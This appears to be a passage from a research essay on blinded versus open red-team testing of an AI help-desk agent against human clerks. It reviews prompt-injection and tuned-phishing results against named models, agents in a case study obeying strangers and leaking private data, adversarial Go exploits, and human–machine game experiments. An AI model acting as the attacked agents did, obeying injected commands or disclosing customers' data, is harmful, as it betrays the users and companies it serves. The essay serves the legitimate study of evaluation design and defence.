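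Prompt injection is the main attack that a blinded attacker risks wasting on a clerk, but it can also backfire against an AI. In the *SEA* tests, adding commands aimed at the AI raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 68.8%, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the commands made that model more cautious. An attacker who knows only that the target is an AI still cannot tell whether prompt injection will help or backfire.

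The phishing tests show the same pattern. An agent's score depended more on which model it used than on which model the emails had been tuned to fool. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all the tuned emails, including those written for other models, while Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 often missed them. So telling attackers in an open test that the target is an AI helps them less than naming the model would. If the open test would not reveal the model's name either, a blinded test withholds only the fact that the target is an AI.

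The evidence suggests that blinding red teamers has little downside when the threat model allows only persuasion, and more when it also allows technical attacks. The main weakness in this evidence is that the fraud and phishing studies had no human targets. The dark-pattern experiment did, but it tested a badly designed checkout page, which can't respond to a target's objections.

### Retrying, copying and remembering

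Even an attack that works equally well on a clerk and an AI agent may call for different tactics after it fails, because a clerk may remember it or mention it to a colleague, unlike an agent that starts every chat afresh. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story has a 15% chance of working on a clerk the first time, and each refusal halves the chance for the next attempt. Ten attempts then succeed at least once 27% of the time, compared with 80% if the clerk forgot each one. The first three attempts alone succeed at least once 24% of the time, so an attacker who knows the target is a clerk should stop after about three and come back when someone else is on shift. Against an agent that forgets each attempt, they should keep going. An attacker who doesn't know which target they face doesn't know which tactic to use, and loses something even if the same story is best for both. Nobody seems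 to have measured how fast a real clerk's suspicion grows in a test like this.

Attackers can also rehearse against an AI. The emails in the phishing tests improved because their writer could try version after version on the target model. Tan and colleagues scored each set of emails on how many the agent missed, how often it did what they asked, and how well it told them from ordinary mail. Scores near 1 were the worst for the agent. Against Qwen3.7-Plus, tuning raised the score from 0.12 to 0.95. A thief who can get hold of the model behind a help desk could do the same in private. The thief can't practise on a copy of a human clerk, but could try out a story on clerks at other companies.

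Copying also affects how much harm a successful attack does. Wu and colleagues point out that one deceptive web page can mislead thousands of identical agents, whereas a story that fools one clerk may fail with a more careful one. At the same success rate, attacks can therefore do much more harm when the target is an AI, however the company tests it. But a company that learns of the attack can correct every copy of its agent at once.

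These differences are shrinking because some AI agents now keep memories and talk to one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents lasting memory, email accounts and a shared chat server, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. Some agents obeyed strangers and disclosed private information, and unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. But in one case an agent rejected an attempt at manipulation, and in another, agents coordinated over a suspicious request, much as clerks might. Because these are case studies, they don't establish how often agents behave in these ways.

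A company testing an AI help-desk agent with lasting memory has to decide whether to erase that memory between red teamers. Erasing it makes the attempts easier to compare, because every attacker starts with an agent that hasn't heard earlier attackers' stories. It also makes the agent easier to fool than the one real thieves would face. The company can't erase a human clerk's memory, so it would need a new clerk for each attacker to keep the two tests alike.

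## Do people act differently when they believe they face a machine?

Even if the same story works best on both the AI agent and the clerk, attackers may press it harder on one than on the other. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar question by paying people to play simple games with a partner who is, or is said to be, a machine. The players weren't trying to get an address out of anyone, but unlike an ordinary red-teaming exercise, these games can separate how the target behaves from what the attacker believes about it.

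### True and false labels

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) most clearly separates the effect of believing one faces a machine from the effect of actually facing one. The study recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

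About half of the players had a human partner, and the rest had a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes long defection. The experimenters told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. Among players with a human partner, 170 were told their partner was human and 180 were told it was a bot. Among players with a bot, 188 were told their partner was a bot and 160 were told it was human.

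People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans, averaged over whether the partner was labeled a bot or a human. This difference arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds, while the bots kept it steady. The label had a larger effect, with people cooperating about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot.

If being labelled a bot lowers cooperation by ten points for bots and humans alike, these averages imply that people cooperated about 41% of the time with known bots and about 46% of the time with known humans. So bots lead by five points when both carry the same label, but trail by about five when the labels are true. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with the conclusion of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that disclosure wiped out the bots' advantage. A company that wants to know how its AI agent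 and its human clerk hold up under equal treatment could likewise rank them in the wrong order if its testers know which is which.

The label made no detectable difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. If red teamers behave similarly, the label might have little effect in a test that allows one message per attacker and much more in one that allows a whole afternoon.

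The bots' own reaction may also account for part of the ten points. S++ keeps a running estimate of its likely earnings, and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. Partners who knew they were playing a bot defected more, so those bots' estimates fell further. A clerk who meets a pushy attacker will probably grow warier too. What organisers tell the attacker can therefore indirectly change how the target behaves.

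Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty with advice. They told another 190 people truthfully that their partner was a bot, and added that, according to the data, people did better if they treated the bot as if it were human. This group behaved essentially like those who got no advice. One sentence of advice is a weak intervention, but most organisers would think of giving about that much. Telling red teamers to treat both targets alike may not make them do it.

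Every participant in the experiment was told they faced either a bot or a human, so it cannot show how blinded attackers would behave. They might treat everyone much as they treat a human clerk, if the word "bot" made participants harsher, or much as they treat an AI, if the word "human" made participants kinder.

### Expecting cooperation and taking advantage of it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they feel free to exploit it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to find out which in *Algorithm exploitation*. The AI players copied the behaviour of human players in the same game, so an AI partner was as likely to cooperate as a human one. Each person played once and was told truthfully whether their partner was an AI or a human.

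The Trust game separates the two explanations best. The first player can end the game, with 30 points for each, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The first player has already cooperated by then, so distrust cannot explain a selfish choice by the second.

| Game | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
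|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game. But in the first three games, where a player who expects the partner to cooperate can earn more by defecting, people defected more often against the AI. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner costs the defector money, though it leaves the partner even worse off. The overall difference between AI and human partners in that game was small enough to be chance. This counts against the idea that people just want to beat machines, since a player who wanted that could have done it in the stag hunt by giving up a little money.

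Karpus and colleagues also designed a new game that let the partner take a risk that could only help the other player. When a human partner took the risk, 43% of participants returned the kindness, compared with 22% when the partner was an AI. People who exploited the AI also reported much less guilt than people who exploited a human.

A red teamer at the help desk can reach a similar point when the clerk has believed the story about a lost parcel and opened the customer's record, and the red teamer must decide whether to ask for the address. If red teamers feel what these players felt, some will hesitate with the clerk but continue with the AI agent. The clerk would then look more robust than they are, because some red teamers never asked them for the address.

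### Where the difference shrinks

The reluctance to exploit people but not machines varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American players. As second players in the Trust game, the Japanese cooperated with a human 66% of the time and with an AI 56% of the time, compared with 75% and 34% for the Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese cooperated with a human 41% of the time and with an AI 42% of the time.

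Americans also reported less guilt after exploiting an AI than after exploiting a human, averaging 0.7 against 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. The Japanese average after exploiting an AI was 2.5. The study does not establish that Japanese players treat AIs and humans alike, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference in Japan of the size it observed. It is safer to conclude that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though the Trust game supports this fairly well and the prisoner's dilemma hardly at all. Being told that the target is an AI may therefore affect members of an international red team very differently.

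The type of game matters too, though not consistently. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between human and artificial partners when people played the prisoner's dilemma once, which conflicts with the American result above. When people played it repeatedly, they cooperated less with the artificial agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate, even though the agent was acting on behalf of a human.

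A leak from a help desk mainly harms the customer, whether a human or an AI answered the chat. If attackers thought mainly of the customer, they would have no reason to go easier on a human clerk than on an AI. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that people consider how their treatment of a machine affects someone else. Participants bargained over 100 points with another participant or with a GPT-based agent, and proposers offered more to humans. In one version, the agent's earnings could affect another participant's pay. Proposers were not detectably more generous to the agent in that version, but people receiving its unfair offers accepted them significantly more often. In most red-teaming exercises the customer is a made-up record, so a human clerk is the only person the attacker could feel bad about.

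A machine's behavior can affect how people treat it as much as the fact that it is a machine. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,152 people, who could exchange messages with AI agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did.

The penalty may vanish with a more recent model and free conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with one another. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a human. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. People who could chat with a human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points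 less than those who could chat with the AI.

People still played differently with the AI than with a human. With a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. An estimated 40% of people used it with a human and almost none with the AI. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate whatever happened, which 40% of people did, compared with 15% with a human. People also reasoned more about payoffs and the credibility of promises in their messages to the AI, while their messages to humans were short and mostly just agreed to cooperate.

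The comparison between human and AI partners has several weaknesses. The groups with human partners played in a different laboratory and had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. GPT-5.2 was also unusually cooperative, opening nearly every game by cooperating and rarely defecting first. Because no one was misled about whether their partner was an AI, the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the AI's cooperation. The estimated shares of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players are also uncertain, because the two strategies differ only after a partner defects, and nearly everyone cooperated.

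The change in the messages may be the most useful finding for red teaming, because attacks on a help desk consist of messages. If people argue with an AI but merely coordinate with a human, attackers who know which one they face may send different messages without deciding to change tactics. The AI and the human would then not face the same test.

### Expecting a machine to reason further

Beliefs about machines also affect how strategically people try to think. In the beauty contest, a standard game for studying strategic reasoning, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, should choose about 33. A player who expects the others to choose about 33 should go lower, and if everyone repeats this reasoning without limit, everyone picks zero.

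In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against humans and 23 against the models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by picking the same number and sharing the prize.

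Practice may explain some of this, because every student played the humans first. In three of the four sessions, students had encountered several other versions of the game before the one that counted. When Barak and Costa-Gomes analyzed only those sessions, the average difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros remained, but the evidence for it was weaker.

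The students who expected perfect reasoning from the models were wrong. Both models, which were already old versions when the students played in April 2024, chose 50. These students still won, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. A similar mistake could matter more at a help desk, where a red teamer who assumes that the AI agent will detect a simple lie may never try one, even if it would have worked.

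The games therefore lend some support to both biases that red teamers might bring to an open test: going easier on the clerk out of guilt, and giving up on the AI agent because it seems too clever. These biases push the comparison in opposite directions, and an open test shows only their combined effect. The experiments so far have not shown which would be larger for professional red teamers.

### From small games to paid attackers

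There are good reasons to doubt that the figures apply to red teamers. In the American experiments, a point was worth two cents, so a second player in the Trust game who betrayed their partner gained 60 cents. Most of the players were online workers or students with no training in deception. They were also free to be kind, whereas a red teamer has a contract to exploit the target and permission from the target's employer, which should weaken any qualms. Professionals who have deceived many people before presumably also have fewer qualms about doing it again.

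But the games were also very mild. Players pressed a button marked with a star and never spoke to the person they were exploiting. A red teamer may have to spend half an hour lying to a patient, friendly clerk about an illness in the family. That could cause more guilt than making a stranger lose 70 points, even in someone with experience.

Cooperation is also an imperfect proxy for attack. Anyone can defect by pressing a different button, so the games measure willingness but barely measure ability. Getting an address out of a clerk takes skill and patience, and a willing attacker may still fail, so a ten-point drop in cooperation does not imply a ten-point rise in attack success. The games show that a label alone can change how people treat the same partner, so the label is worth controlling, but they do not show how large the correction should be. Experiments on professional hackers and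 games in which strong players are trying to win come closer to measuring that.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's base. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Both men knew they were playing a program. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, quotes Komincz as saying the games showed him how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. His usual methods worked partly because his opponents were human, and the same may be true of a red teamer's best stories.

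Komincz then played a new version of the program in a live exhibition match in January 2019 and won. Korzekwa (2019) recounts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that Komincz discovered the program mishandled its units in response to a certain kind of harassment, and kept exploiting this. A strong human would have changed their response after a few such raids.

This may show what an informed opponent can do, but there are other possible explanations. The new version had to move a camera around the map as humans do, while the earlier ones had seen the whole map at once. It had also trained for only half as long as the versions that beat Komincz in December. Korzekwa suspects these handicaps mattered most, though he finds it hard to dismiss the idea that the program had exploitable flaws all along. Komincz had also played five games against earlier versions, so he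 had practice as well as knowledge.

In DeepMind's next test, experimental versions of AlphaStar played on the European ladder, the public ranking system that pairs players of similar skill. According to *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the July 2019 announcement by the game's publisher, Blizzard, players could opt in to being matched with AlphaStar but would not be told which games were against it. The normal matching rules applied, and a loss to AlphaStar lowered a player's rating like any other loss, so players had no reason to treat a game as an experiment.

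DeepMind said it kept the program anonymous to see how the program did when players "use their usual mix of strategies", under the same conditions from match to match. It had reason to expect that players who knew they faced a program would play differently. In its January announcement, DeepMind noted that professionals had easily beaten earlier StarCraft programs by finding inventive ways to provoke mistakes.

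DeepMind reported the result in October 2019 in a second post with the same main title, *AlphaStar* (2019). The program ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races.

The AlphaStar evaluation is the closest existing match to a blinded help-desk test. Skilled players faced humans and an AI through the same channel and tried hard to beat both, and everyone was rated on the same scale. AlphaStar's rating is a meaningful measure of its skill at StarCraft because opponents played it roughly as they played everyone else. If they had known it was an AI, its rating would also have depended on how popular the current tricks for beating it were.

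For the same reason, the rank is weak evidence of how AlphaStar would have done against opponents who had prepared for it. Korzekwa looked at recordings that players had published of games against what they believed was AlphaStar. The program sometimes trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, or stuck to a plan that had plainly failed. Komincz, quoted in the October post, said that as a professional he could still spot weaknesses. He or others could plausibly have exploited them deliberately, but no one measured this. DeepMind ran no labelled games on the ladder alongside the anonymous ones, so even in this case the effect of telling players they face an AI is unknown.

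The blinding was also incomplete. Everyone who opted in knew they might face AlphaStar, and some players eventually identified its accounts, as Scientific American reported. But the chance of facing it in any one game was small, so it made sense to play as if the opponent were human. Similarly, a company that places one AI agent among fifty human clerks would learn how the agent handles thieves who assume they are talking to a person, but not how it handles thieves who have started to study it.

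### Attacks on Go programs

The board game Go shows what can happen when players act differently against a machine. The best Go programs have for years been far stronger than any human, measured by games won against opponents who play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat one of them, KataGo, by having it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it only for winning those games. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

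Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, which defeats KataGo mainly through one trick. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it can no longer save the stones, while a competent human would notice in time. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

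This is an extreme case of an attack that works against only one kind of target. A player who did not know whether the opponent was a program or a person would have no reason to try the ring, since it loses to people. They would play ordinary Go and almost always lose to KataGo. The program would have seemed nearly unbeatable in a blinded test but nearly helpless in an open test against a prepared attacker.

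The gap between those two results is much larger than the effect of telling an attacker that the opponent is an AI. Wang and colleagues had access to KataGo and could practise against it as often as their computers allowed. Before their trick was public, a Go player who was merely told "this is a program" gained little. Once it was public, a player told the same thing knew which weakness to try. For the help-desk company, the label will likewise become more useful to attackers as tricks that work on AI agents spread. Blinded and open tests of the same agent and clerks may therefore agree this year and disagree next year.

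The company also cannot count on repairing the agent after each discovery. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-made positions that contained the trap, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing the type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were further variations on the ring.

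## What happens when professional attackers are told what they may be facing?

Go players who had learned the ring trick knew exactly what to do when they heard that their opponent was a program. Red teamers often get much vaguer information. The Tularosa study, an American experiment, tested how one vague sentence affects professionals attacking a computer network. The hidden fact was whether the network contained decoys, not whether the target was an AI or a human, so the figures don't carry over directly to the help desk. But it is the closest experiment on professionals to the help-desk test, because the participants were working red teamers with a full day to attack, and the organisers varied the presence of decoys and the warning about them separately.

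### One network, four groups

In the experiment described in *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), each participant attacked their own copy of a simulated company network, with 25 Windows machines, 25 Linux machines and 130 invented user accounts. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which are fake machines that respond to a scan almost exactly as real ones do. Every attempt to break into a decoy failed, and the decoy recorded it.

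Each participant played a member of a hacking group that already had a foothold in the network and wanted to learn as much as possible about it without spoiling later operations. They worked alone, on a laptop with more than 600 security tools, and reported what they found to imaginary teammates in a chat program. The organisers didn't give them a file to steal or a score to reach, because they thought a fixed goal would change how people behaved. The study therefore has no single attack success rate. The researchers reconstructed each attacker's progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and the attackers' own reports.

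The instructions for about half of the participants included an extra sentence, "There may be deception on the network." In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, the main report of the results, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) write at one point that everyone whose network had decoys received this sentence. This is a mistake. In the slides for the paper, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues show that the "informed" groups received it, with or without decoys, which fits the rest of the analysis.

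This is almost a crossed design, since some participants got a true warning, some a false one and some none. But no one was told that the network definitely had decoys, or that it had none. For a help desk, the equivalent comparison is between saying nothing and saying "it may be an AI". The experiment doesn't test the equivalent of "it is an AI", which is what attackers are told in an open test.

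The main analysis includes 123 of the 139 professionals who took part. The researchers excluded everyone from two sessions, one with data problems and one that started late, as well as one person who did not meet the entry criteria. On average, participants had almost eight years of experience in computer security and about four in breaking into networks. The table shows the first day's results.

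| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins each person reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts per person from one common attack on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| On-screen success messages from that attack, whole group | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| On-screen failure messages from that attack, whole group | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
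| People who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Decoys each person targeted | – | – | 1.7 | 3.42 |
| Minutes to first contact with a decoy | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |

The common attack is EternalBlue, a well-known way of breaking into Windows machines. The organisers had deliberately left several Windows machines vulnerable to it. The alerts come from a standard intrusion detector that the researchers ran on the recorded traffic afterwards.

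### Hunting for the deception

On the networks with decoys, warning attackers about deception seems to have made them less careful, at least at first. Warned attackers touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others. They also targeted twice as many decoys in Metasploit, a popular tool for launching attacks. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that people went looking for the deception. One warned participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

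The decoys' records show that warned attackers set off more of the alerts triggered by a single packet or a broad scan, but fewer of those triggered by examining one machine closely. They looked at more machines and probed each one less. Only 11 of the 30 warned attackers ever tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who were not warned. The two groups did not differ detectably in the total number of packets they sent to decoys, so the warning seems to have changed how attackers used their effort more than how much of it they wasted.

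Only the participant who complained of wasted time correctly identified any decoys. They also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Attackers who faced decoys without a warning collected nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group, apparently because they kept retrying an attack that could never work. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these attackers blamed their tools or themselves for the failures. Giving up early saves time when the target is a decoy, but retrying is often a good tactic against an AI agent that starts every chat afresh. A warning that makes attackers give up sooner could therefore make the agent look more robust.

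Real criminals might also search less eagerly than the participants, who faced no defenders on the simulated network and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### When the warning was false

The group that was warned but faced no decoys is the most interesting for the help desk, because only the attackers' beliefs can explain any difference from the group with neither. (The paper labels this group "AI", which stands for "decoys absent, informed", not artificial intelligence.) Its members reported an average of 4.8 successful break-ins, compared with 8.4 for people who attacked the same network without the warning. Four of the 28 warned attackers copied valuable files, compared with nine of the 35 unwarned.

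Some attackers blamed defences that did not exist. One described the network as "filled with deception" and reported spending most of the day on dead ends. Another praised the "successful deception" that had supposedly prevented any break-in.

But none of the differences between these two groups was statistically significant, and the intrusion detector recorded almost the same number of EternalBlue alerts in each, 3.82 and 3.87 per person. The number of reported break-ins also depends on what people chose to write down. 13% of participants sent no chat messages, while others sent as many as 304. Someone who gets into a real machine but suspects it is fake may not report it as a success. The false warning may therefore have reduced attackers' confidence more than their actual success.

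The same could happen at the help desk. A red teamer who thinks a language model invented the customer's address might not report a genuine leak. A judge who reads the transcripts and has the real address would catch the leak.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think a false warning would have a larger effect on a real network than on their simulated one, which was unusually clean, because a suspicious attacker could misread the many untidy records and half-broken machines on a real network. Their prediction is plausible, but the study can't confirm it.

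### How far the numbers can be trusted

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work, is below 0.05. By this standard, the warning had a significant effect on the number of decoys targeted (p = 0.004), attempts to log in to them (p = 0.004) and the time to first contact (p = 0.035). The paper reports no significant effect on successful break-ins, with or without decoys.

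The decoys themselves did reduce reported break-ins (p = 0.011), but even this result is less secure than it looks. An earlier doctoral dissertation on the same data, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020), made the same comparison and got a p-value of 0.076.

The steep drop in EternalBlue alerts, to 0.87 in the group with both decoys and a warning, should also be read cautiously. According to Ferguson-Walter, only 17, 10, 8 and 6 people in the four groups set off any such alert, so a few very active attackers could change a group's average substantially. The only difference between individual groups that reached the significance threshold, at 0.050, was between the group with both decoys and a warning and the group with neither, so it combines the effects of the warning and the decoys.

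The 2021 paper also contains some numerical slips. It reports a p-value of 0.014 for the EternalBlue alerts, but the accompanying test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 for a comparison of four groups. For attempts to use a stolen administrator account, it reports 0.0034, but the statistic corresponds to about 0.034. It also reports an average of 1.4 reported break-ins on networks with decoys, which is lower than the average of either group that had them. These slips don't reverse any result, but they are a reason not to rely on the borderline ones.

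The number of comparisons is a more general problem. The paper's summary of findings has more than twenty entries, and the researchers left out other, non-significant comparisons for lack of space. If they made forty comparisons and nothing had any effect, about two would still have p-values below 0.05. The results with p-values near 0.004, which concern hunting for decoys, are much less likely to be flukes of this kind.

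Those p-values may still be too small because of how the organisers assigned people to groups. Participants came in sessions of up to ten, and where possible everyone in a session got the same instructions and the same kind of network. This stopped warned people from tipping off the others. But if one session happened to have unusually skilled attackers, their skill would look like an effect of the warning. A few sessions per group protect against this much less than thirty people assigned one by one would.

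The warning may not even have changed what people believed. When the day ended, participants said whether they thought there had been deception, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Warned participants averaged 3.21 and the others 2.58, a difference that could be due to chance. The presence of decoys made a larger and clearly significant difference, with participants averaging 3.60 when there were decoys on the network and 2.19 when there weren't. By the time they were asked, everyone had spent hours forming their own opinion, so the question may have come too late to detect the warning's effect. An organiser who wants to know what red teamers believe about their target should probably ask early in the exercise as well as at the end.

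On a cautious reading, the sentence redirected attackers' attention, but its effect on how much they achieved is unknown. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that decoys work best when attackers also know about them.

### A more specific warning

Before the main study, *Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017) reported pilot studies by researchers at the US National Security Agency. Small red teams attacked an operational network while observers recorded what the teams said. One team faced decoys without knowing it, another faced decoys after being warned, and a third was warned although there were no decoys.

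In the pilots, attackers were specifically warned to expect decoy systems, and they started more slowly. In the main study, the vaguer sentence made attackers start on the decoys faster. The two experiments differed in too many ways to prove that the wording caused the difference. Still, it makes sense that attackers would watch for a trap if they knew what kind to expect, but would first have to find out what it was if they had been told only of "deception".

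In the recordings, attackers explained similar events differently depending on whether they had been warned about decoys. When a reliable attack failed, one unwarned red teamer said, "I might have done something dumb." Warned teams that saw similar behaviour spent a long time checking whether the machine was real. One team became suspicious of a real machine partly because it seemed to belong to someone whose surname had no vowels. Another check compared machine names with the staff directory, on the mistaken assumption that the names followed a fixed pattern. One red teamer later said the warning had made identifying the real machines one of their first tasks, ahead of attacking the most interesting ones.

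A blinded red teamer testing the help desk could make the same kind of mistake. They might decide that a clerk is an AI because the replies are polite and well punctuated, or that an AI agent is a clerk because it makes a typing error, and then treat everything that follows as confirmation.

### Looking for bias in the attackers' notes

Psychologists call these two mistakes confirmation bias and the framing effect. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. A framing effect occurs when a different description of the same situation changes what people decide. Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate (2019), in *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?*, looked for biases like these in data from the pilots, and the dissertation then looked for them in the first day's written reports from the main study.

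It found 119 signs of bias: 9 in the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 23 in the group with only a warning, 27 in the group with only decoys and 60 in the group with both. The scoring rules produced some of this pattern, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears that warnings cloud attackers' judgment. Calling a real machine a fake was one example of a framing effect, but only if the attacker had been warned. Attacking a decoy counted as confirmation bias, and only people with decoys could do that. A single expert did the scoring, and Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that the rules explain much of the difference between groups.

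*Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* (Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues, 2024) later reanalyzed the data with a new method and again found both biases. The framing effect also seemed to reduce attackers' interactions with the machines on the network. If that holds up, it supports the idea that a warning can reduce the effort attackers put into the target itself. But the reanalysis covers the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

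Newer experiments try to provoke biases instead of searching for them afterwards. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes studies that build "triggers" for particular biases into a simulated network. The third study put 20 red teamers to work for two eight-hour days each, according to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025), a data sheet from IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. One of the biases is base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. Someone attacking a help desk with this bias would gain little from knowing that nine in ten chats go to an AI.

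### When everyone expects a trap

At the help desk, attackers' behaviour will also depend on how easily they can tell the two targets apart. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) varied this using a simplified hacking game called HackIT. Their 48 players were not professionals but had passed a short quiz on computer security. Half of the network's 40 machines were honeypots, decoys meant to attract attackers. Players earned 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot.

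All the players read that the defenders might use deception, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a warning. It compared three kinds of network. In the first, honeypots had their usual telltale features, such as an outdated operating system. In the second, the honeypots looked like real machines. In the third, the real machines also looked like honeypots. Both kinds of disguise increased the share of attacks that went to honeypots.

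The disguises may not have fooled anyone, though, because they also changed how hard the machines were to break into. An attack always worked on an undisguised honeypot, but only 40% of the time on a disguised honeypot or an ordinary real machine, and 80% of the time on a disguised real machine. A player who picked machines at random and kept trying each one until an attack worked would need one attempt on an undisguised honeypot and an average of 2.5 on an ordinary real machine, so 29% of attempts would go to honeypots. That share would rise to 50% if the honeypots were disguised, and to 67% if both kinds of machine were. If failed attempts count as attacks, as they appear to, the share of attacks on honeypots would have risen even if players ignored how the machines looked. The share of successful attacks that hit honeypots did not differ significantly between the three networks, and neither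 did the players' scores.

The players' efforts to get information are more revealing. They could run a command that estimated whether a machine was a honeypot. It took about ten seconds of their hour and, according to the instructions, was only 50% reliable. Afterwards, players said that commands of this kind were not worth the time, yet they had used them often, and more than half said that the estimates had influenced which machines they attacked. Like the red teamers in the pilots, they spent time trying to find out what they faced even when the answer was of little use.

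### "It may be an AI"

In a blinded test at the help desk, the company can either say nothing about who is answering or tell red teamers that it may be an AI or a human. The Tularosa results suggest that these two methods may produce different findings. People who are told nothing tend to rely on what they already assume, and Tularosa's unwarned attackers mostly treated every machine as real. If red teamers are told that the identity is uncertain, they may start by trying to find out which it is.

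Attackers who first try to find out whether they are facing an AI have fewer attempts left for the attack itself. In the earlier worked example, informed attackers with ten attempts got the address from the AI agent 95% of the time and from the clerk 80% of the time. Suppose attackers who are told "it may be an AI" use three of their ten attempts on questions meant only to reveal which target they face, and the questions always work. Against the agent, they have two attempts at persuasion and five machine tricks left, and they succeed 86% of the time. Against the clerk, they have seven attempts at persuasion left and succeed 68% of the time. Both targets look safer than they would against informed attackers, and the gap between them grows from 15 points to 18. If the questions don't work, the attackers have lost three attempts and still have to guess.

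A decoy holds nothing worth stealing, so an attacker who spots one can do no better than leave. But at the help desk, both the AI agent and the clerk can open the customer's record, and an attacker who learns which one is answering can switch to attacks that suit that target. Time spent finding out is therefore more likely to help the attacker at the help desk than it was on the Tularosa network.

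The difference also affects Kerckhoffs's argument that testers should assume an informed enemy. The Tularosa warning was true for attackers who did face decoys, but there is no sign that it helped them. They knew to be suspicious but not which machines to suspect. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that precise details, such as which parts of the network hold decoys, would make the decoys less effective. "This chat is with an AI" is similarly precise, since attackers can use it to choose which tricks to try next. Because "It may be an AI" lacks this precision, a test that uses it could leave attackers worse off than either full information or silence would.

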